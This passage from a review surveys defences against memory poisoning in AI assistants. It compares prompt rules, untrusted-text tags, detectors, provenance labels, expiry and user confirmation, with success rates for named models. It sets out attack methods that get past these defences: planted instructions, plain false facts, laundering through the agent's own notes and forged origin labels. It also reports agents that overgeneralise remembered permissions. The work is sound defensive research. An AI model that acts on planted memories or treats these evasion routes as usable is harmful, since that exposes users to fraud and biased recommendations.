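The easiest defence is to tell the model not to save things just because a document asks it to. Pulipaka and colleagues tried four versions of this on the models they had attacked. The first added a simple rule to the model's instructions. The second used software to reword the rule repeatedly, looking for versions that stopped more attacks. The third wrapped outside text in tags that marked it as untrusted, with a strict reminder not to save anything inside them. The fourth combined the tags with the simple rule. The researchers then used the defended prompts to search for a new attack, as an attacker who knew the defences might.

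The table shows how often the models still saved a false memory about the user's tastes, beliefs or circumstances. The first figure is for the original attack and the second for the adapted one.

| Model | Simple rule | Optimised rule | Marked text | Marked text and simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
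| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

The simple rule did almost nothing for GPT-5.5, which had saved 99.8% of the false memories without any defence. The optimised rule seemed to nearly solve the problem against the original attack, but Kimi's rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6% once the attack adapted to it. No single version worked for every model. If each provider had picked the version that did best against the adapted attack, the rate would have been 3% or less for five of the models and 25% for DeepSeek. But that choice relies on hindsight. The adapted attack also sometimes did worse than the original, so a more persistent attacker could probably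 do better than either.

The two rules didn't stop models from saving what users directly asked them to save. A harder case is a user who wants the assistant to remember something from a document, such as the dates in a school calendar. A strict ban on saving from outside text would block those dates along with an attacker's instructions.

Pulipaka and colleagues also had a second model scan documents and remove planted text before the assistant saw it. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 out of 1 at locating the text. Another detector, which examined the model's internal numbers as it read, could tell poisoned documents from clean ones after training on as few as 125 examples. Both detectors looked for text that tries to get something saved to memory, but an attack can often succeed without such text.

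Dash and colleagues tested whether four existing filters against prompt injection would also protect memory. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of poisoning attempts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of the attacks with obvious signs of manipulation, such as an order to remember something. It caught only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information, such as a network guide describing re-entering one's password at a certain website as standard procedure. Adapting the filter to memory attacks lowered its overall catch rate to 62%. Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap when they asked ChatGPT to look for prompt injections in GhostWriter's messages. It detected 85% of the bluntly worded messages and 6% of the polite ones.

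Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested Aegis, a memory system from Karunanidhi's own company, against an attack that contained no instructions, only plain false statements, such as that a user with 20 Spotify playlists had 15. Aegis has a filter that catches 83% of ordinary indirect injections, but it let in all 360 false statements. The system's accuracy on questions about past conversations fell from 85% to 30%. A better filter of the same kind wouldn't help, because rejecting such statements requires knowing facts like how many playlists the user has. However, the attacker knew which questions were coming and could word the false statements to match. The result is still more credible because it reflects badly on Karunanidhi's own product.

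One alternative is to save less. In Dash and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw, which saves fairly little, stored 8% of plain false facts, while Hermes, which saves more, stored 65%. An agent that saves less presumably stores fewer true facts too.

Torres and colleagues built a more selective defence, AM-Sentry, which checks a memory's source as well as its content. A model scores each candidate memory, and a formula turns the scores into a decision. At the strictest level, the model scores seven items, including possible harm, trust in the source and whether anyone could verify the claim. A second model then looks for signs that the message has manipulated the first. This level reduced the share of attacks that reached memory from about 98% to an average of 15% for three of the four models tested. The fourth, the small Llama 3.1 8B, handled the checklist poorly and let in 77%.

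AM-Sentry's middle level shows how a sensible-looking formula can miss the point. It calculates a memory's vulnerability as

type × (1 − origin)

and rejects any memory that scores 0.6 or more. An instruction counts as 1 for type, a preference as 0.5, contact information as 0.1 and a fact as 0. A false preference therefore scores at most 0.5 even if its source is completely unknown, and a colleague's false new email address scores at most 0.1. Only a separate score for usefulness and reliability can keep them out. With GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this level still let in at least 70% of the attacks.

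The software could also ask the user before saving a memory about them, since they are usually the best judge of it. *memorywire* (2026) describes a system that shows a reviewer each proposed change beside what memory already contains and saves it only if the reviewer approves. Most people would notice an unfamiliar travel agent, but they would have more trouble checking a supplier's bank details, which few people know by heart.

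Frequent questions are also annoying. Participants in *MemoSync* (2026), a study of developers working with AI agents, wanted fewer repeated confirmations. One thought a stated preference about how to name variables should go straight into memory. Someone who approves 20 such notes a day may not read the next one, so it makes sense to ask only about memories that could cost the user money or that came from outside.

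### Recording where a memory came from

Even when a memory's wording gives no clue that it is false, the software may have a record of where the memory came from: the user, a document, a tool or the model's own inference. This record is called provenance. Agents can lose it without any attack. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the memories of two agents for proposals that the user had never accepted. Of the proposals that the agents had stored, 86% to 100% appeared as confirmed information.

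A label has no effect until the software uses it. Aegis ranks memories by adding up several scores, including one for similarity to the request and one for trust in the source. Ordinary conversation with the user gets a trust score of 0.7 and outside content gets 0. A true memory from the user therefore outranks a false one from a web page only if the false one's advantage in similarity is less than

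0.7 × (weight on trust) / (weight on similarity)

With Aegis's default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, the limit is 0.175, but the false statements had an advantage of 0.32 because their wording resembled the questions. The defence made no measurable difference, as accuracy was 32% with it and 30% without it.

Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the limit to 0.544 and accuracy to 48%. But the new weights shut out nearly all outside content, true or false. In a test with no attack, where the correct answers came from outside sources, accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. An assistant with these settings would ignore a real airline email about a changed departure time along with a fraudster's email. Karunanidhi instead proposes a quota that limits how much of the retrieved material can come from untrusted sources.

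Other researchers have also found that provenance helps only modestly when it is used just to give a memory less weight. *MemPoison* (2026) compared twelve defences on ten models. Poisoned memories corrupted 63% of responses without a defence and 52% when retrieval favoured reliable sources. Checking memories before saving them worked much better. A consistency check cut the figure to 20%, and a model acting as judge cut it to 18%. A mixed defence did best, cutting it to 11% while keeping accuracy on clean tasks within one percentage point of the undefended figure. Memories that seemed harmless until a particular situation arose were the hardest to stop.

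*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) tested provenance labels against PipePoison, an attack optimised without knowledge of the defences it would face. The attack succeeded 67% to 73% of the time against undefended agents and 51% to 56% of the time when the software labelled memories from tools as untrusted. The software still retrieved the labelled memories about as often, but the agents were somewhat less likely to act on them.

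Provenance, which means scoring memories by their origin, did much better in *Forget to Improve* (2026), a study of small models that run on a user's own device. It reduced the success rate of injections from about 80% to zero. But some injections succeeded again when attackers forged the origin label to make a planted memory look like the agent's own work.

An attacker may not have to forge anything. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes how ordinary use can hide a memory's untrusted origin. When an agent reads a web page and writes a note in its own words, the note then counts as the agent's. A trusted tool may repeat the attacker's text, or the attacker may plant the same claim in several places so that the copies seem to confirm one another.

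Louck's system, TMA-NM, fixes the label when text first arrives and passes it on to everything derived from that text. Suppose an email gives a new bank account for the plumber. Neither the email nor the agent's summary of it can justify a payment to that account. The agent can pay only if two independent trusted sources, such as a supplier register and a bank, confirm the account, or if the user approves that particular payment. The approval works once and is void if the agent changes the payee or the amount.

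Louck used a computer-checked model of a small memory system to prove that laundering can defeat any defence that relies on a memory's content or on a trail of sources that can be altered, and that TMA-NM's rule withstands it. In tests with eight AI models, laundered attacks produced a harmful action 68% of the time without a defence and in none of 576 attempts with TMA-NM. Every legitimate action with two confirmations still went ahead, while the rest waited for the user's approval.

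The zero follows almost directly from the rule, because the software refuses any action that relies on unconfirmed outside information. The tests don't show whether a commercial product could label every source correctly. The "Summarize with AI" buttons, for example, put a company's words where the user normally types, so a simple system would label them as the user's own. A product would have to treat a request that arrives through a link as outside text, at least until the user has read it. TMA-NM deliberately lets untrusted memories influence answers, so it could stop a payment to a fraudster but not a biased recommendation.

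### Contradictions, expiry and deletion

The most effective of the eight defences in the PipePoison tests looked for memories that disagreed and reconciled them. It reduced the attack's success rate to between 41% and 48%. The tests favoured this defence because the agent's memory already contained the correct answers. It would miss a false memory on a new subject, because no existing memory would contradict it. If the false memory arrives first, the check may even flag the later, true one as wrong. Faizan suggests that the software should hold a conflicting memory until the user confirms it, instead of replacing the old one automatically.

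Expiry limits how long a planted memory can do damage, and it may remove little useful history, because many memories are useful only briefly. In *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026), reviewers considered 36 possible memories from real conversations and imagined using them 30 days later. They judged 21 short-lived, seven worth keeping, and eight in need of checking or clarifying. The sample is small, but it suggests that unconfirmed memories could expire by default.

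Giving old memories less weight is a weaker defence, because a planted memory loses much of its influence only when a newer, relevant one can replace it. After 100 later sessions, PipePoison still succeeded 57% to 66% of the time when the newer memories were about other subjects, and 49% to 59% when they were about the same subject.

Users can also review the assistant's saved memories and delete false ones. Microsoft advises people to remove entries they don't recognise, and suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give its sources. It also advises them to consider clearing the whole memory after clicking a doubtful link, though this deletes their true history along with anything an attacker planted. Copilot lists saved memories, so a user can look for a strange one. A planted memory is harder to find in ChatGPT, whose summary may leave it out. Planted memories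 are also harder to remove if the agent has copied them.

Microsoft says Copilot also filters known injection patterns, separates the user's instructions from outside content and monitors for new attacks. It gives no figures for how many attacks these measures stop. Gemini's notices help only users who read them. Anthropic removed Claude Code's memories from the system prompt, but this doesn't keep false memories out.

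### Reading a memory and acting on it

When retrieving memories, the software can leave out those that don't suit the request. Zhang and colleagues built a small network, MemGate, to do this. With it, 3.5% of responses inappropriately used information from another part of the user's life, down from 27%. Such a filter is unlikely to stop a memory that an attacker wrote to match the subject of the user's request. Zhang and colleagues tested MemGate with honest and dishonest users, but not with memories planted by outsiders.

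Another approach is to treat memories as facts and never as orders. AM-Sentry's retrieval screen applies a version of this rule. It removes instructions that don't come from a trusted source, unverifiable claims from untrusted sources, and memories that contradict trusted ones. By combining the screen with the strictest saving policy, Torres and colleagues reduced GhostWriter's average success rate to below 12% with three of the models and to 20% with Llama. For the first three, the saving policy probably accounted for most of the reduction. If 15% of attacks reached memory and agents acted on about 60% of those, only 9% would have succeeded even without the screen.

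AM-Sentry made the agents only slightly less useful. With an agent called A-MEM, the score for answers about a simulated week of office work fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale, depending on the model and settings. The agents chose the right tool about as often as before. But Torres and colleagues tested only attackers who didn't know about AM-Sentry, and Kimi's results against the adapted attack show how misleading such a test can be.

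Treating memories as facts rather than instructions works best against planted commands, such as "always copy this address on client emails." A memory such as "The client's new address is …" is already phrased as a fact, and can do just as much harm if it is false. To decide whether to believe it, the agent still needs to know where it came from.

The last chance to stop an attack is to ask the user for fresh confirmation before the agent sends money or private data. The software should show the user the actual payee and amount, and it shouldn't accept a remembered permission instead. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested agents that remember permissions. During minor coding tasks, such as deleting an old to-do file, users told the agents things like "you don't need to keep asking me," and the agents saved notes about this. The researchers then gave them high-stakes tasks in which they should have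 asked first. The paper concludes that agents overgeneralise from such harmless exchanges. No attacker was involved, but one could presumably plant a similar note, so the rule about when to ask belongs in software that memories can't change.

### A travel agent the user never chose

Suppose a user asks an assistant in November to summarise a guide to Lisbon. The guide contains a hidden instruction to remember that Larkfield Travel, an invented company, is the user's preferred travel agent. In December, the user asks the assistant for flights to Lisbon.

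A rule against saving from documents, or tags around the page's text, might well stop this version. But a subtler page could state that people planning this kind of trip book with Larkfield, and a memory writer that saves too readily might record that as "The user books with Larkfield."

AM-Sentry's strictest policy wouldn't necessarily reject it. The policy first checks the score for possible harm and rejects anything below 0.6. If the memory passes, the policy averages the scores for trust in the source and absence of sensitive data and gives the result a weight of 0.6. The average of the four remaining items has a weight of 0.4. Suppose Larkfield's claim gets 0 for source and 0 for verifiability but full marks for everything else:

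0.6 × (0 + 1)/2 + 0.4 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.6

The pass mark is 0.4, so an untrusted source alone isn't enough to get the memory rejected. The decision depends on whether the first model classifies a travel preference as harmful and whether the second model detects signs of manipulation.

Faizan's proposed risk score adds 30 points for phrases such as "for future requests", 30 for a company the software hasn't encountered before and 20 for information about a vendor. The hidden order would score 80 and the subtler sentence 50. But a travel agent the user had really found online and liked would also score 50, so it's sensible to ask the user at that score.

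If the memory is saved anyway, its entry should show that it came from a web page in November and that the user never confirmed it. A contradiction check would help if the assistant had already stored that the user books directly with airlines. A 30-day limit on unconfirmed memories might remove the entry just before the user asks about flights. But if the user had clicked a button on Larkfield's site instead of asking for the summary, the entry might wrongly name the user as its source.

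In December, a relevance filter would probably let the memory through, because a travel agent is relevant to a request for flights. A rule against following remembered orders wouldn't remove it either, since "The user prefers Larkfield" is not an order. If the assistant could see the label, it could compare several sellers and explain that Larkfield's name came from a web page. Otherwise, it might show only Larkfield's fares and ask the user to approve a £420 booking. The approval screen would show the correct seller and price, so a user who didn't know that the same seats cost £380 elsewhere would have no reason to refuse.

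### What a record of conduct would need

Personal memory works well when the user can edit it freely. If someone deletes the fact that they are vegetarian, or adds that they love opera, the change mainly affects the advice they get. But people may have a reason to falsify a record that is used to decide whether to trust them. If users could edit the record of their own conduct, a burglar would add that he runs a locksmith's business and delete any requests that the assistant had refused.

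Who should be able to write in the record therefore depends on who is being judged. If it is the user, the provider has to keep the record out of the user's control, as it does with account records, even though this gives the user less privacy. If it is the plumber, the user can write in the record but the plumber can't. This second rule is hard to enforce because an assistant learns about people largely from the messages they send. If an email says "As agreed, here are our new bank details" and the assistant saves that as fact, the plumber, or someone posing as the plumber, has written in the record. A safer entry would record that an email from this address gave new bank details on this date, and that nobody has confirmed them.

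Each entry should also link to its evidence, such as the original email, a payment or a note of a phone call. It should distinguish what the assistant observed from what someone reported and what a model inferred. Otherwise, an agent that stores unaccepted proposals as facts might also record its passing doubt about an invoice as fraud by the plumber. Louck's requirement for two independent sources would make this less likely, but independence is hard to judge because pseudonyms are easy to create, and five complaints from five new accounts may all come from one competitor.

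TMA-NM also keeps a log in which each entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain of codes. This can show that someone has altered the record, but not that the record was originally true. In Louck's tests, removing the log made no difference to how many attacks succeeded, because it is meant to help people investigate afterwards.

People also need a way to correct errors without erasing the history. The person judged should be able to dispute an entry, but someone else should decide, because cheats also want their records changed. In Azarafrooz's scenarios, some attackers tried this by calling their attack an authorised drill. A successful correction should leave the original entry visible and update any summaries made from it. People must also know that the record exists. The plumber probably doesn't know that a customer's Muse keeps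 a page about them, and has no obvious way to read it.

An assistant could use both kinds of memory if the software kept them apart. For example, a user's claim to be a locksmith could shape advice about running a small business, but it wouldn't count as evidence when the same user asked how to open someone else's door, unless a licence or another independent source supported it.

Nobody seems to have built and tested a record of conduct that meets all these requirements. TMA-NM comes closest, but it controls which memories can justify an action, not which people deserve trust. Its published results come from its own developer's simulations, which don't show how often a real person would approve a fraudulent payment. Karunanidhi hasn't built the proposed quota, and Faizan's risk score is only a concept with a short demonstration program. A proper test would need cheats who return under both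 old and new names, as well as honest people whom the record wrongly accuses.
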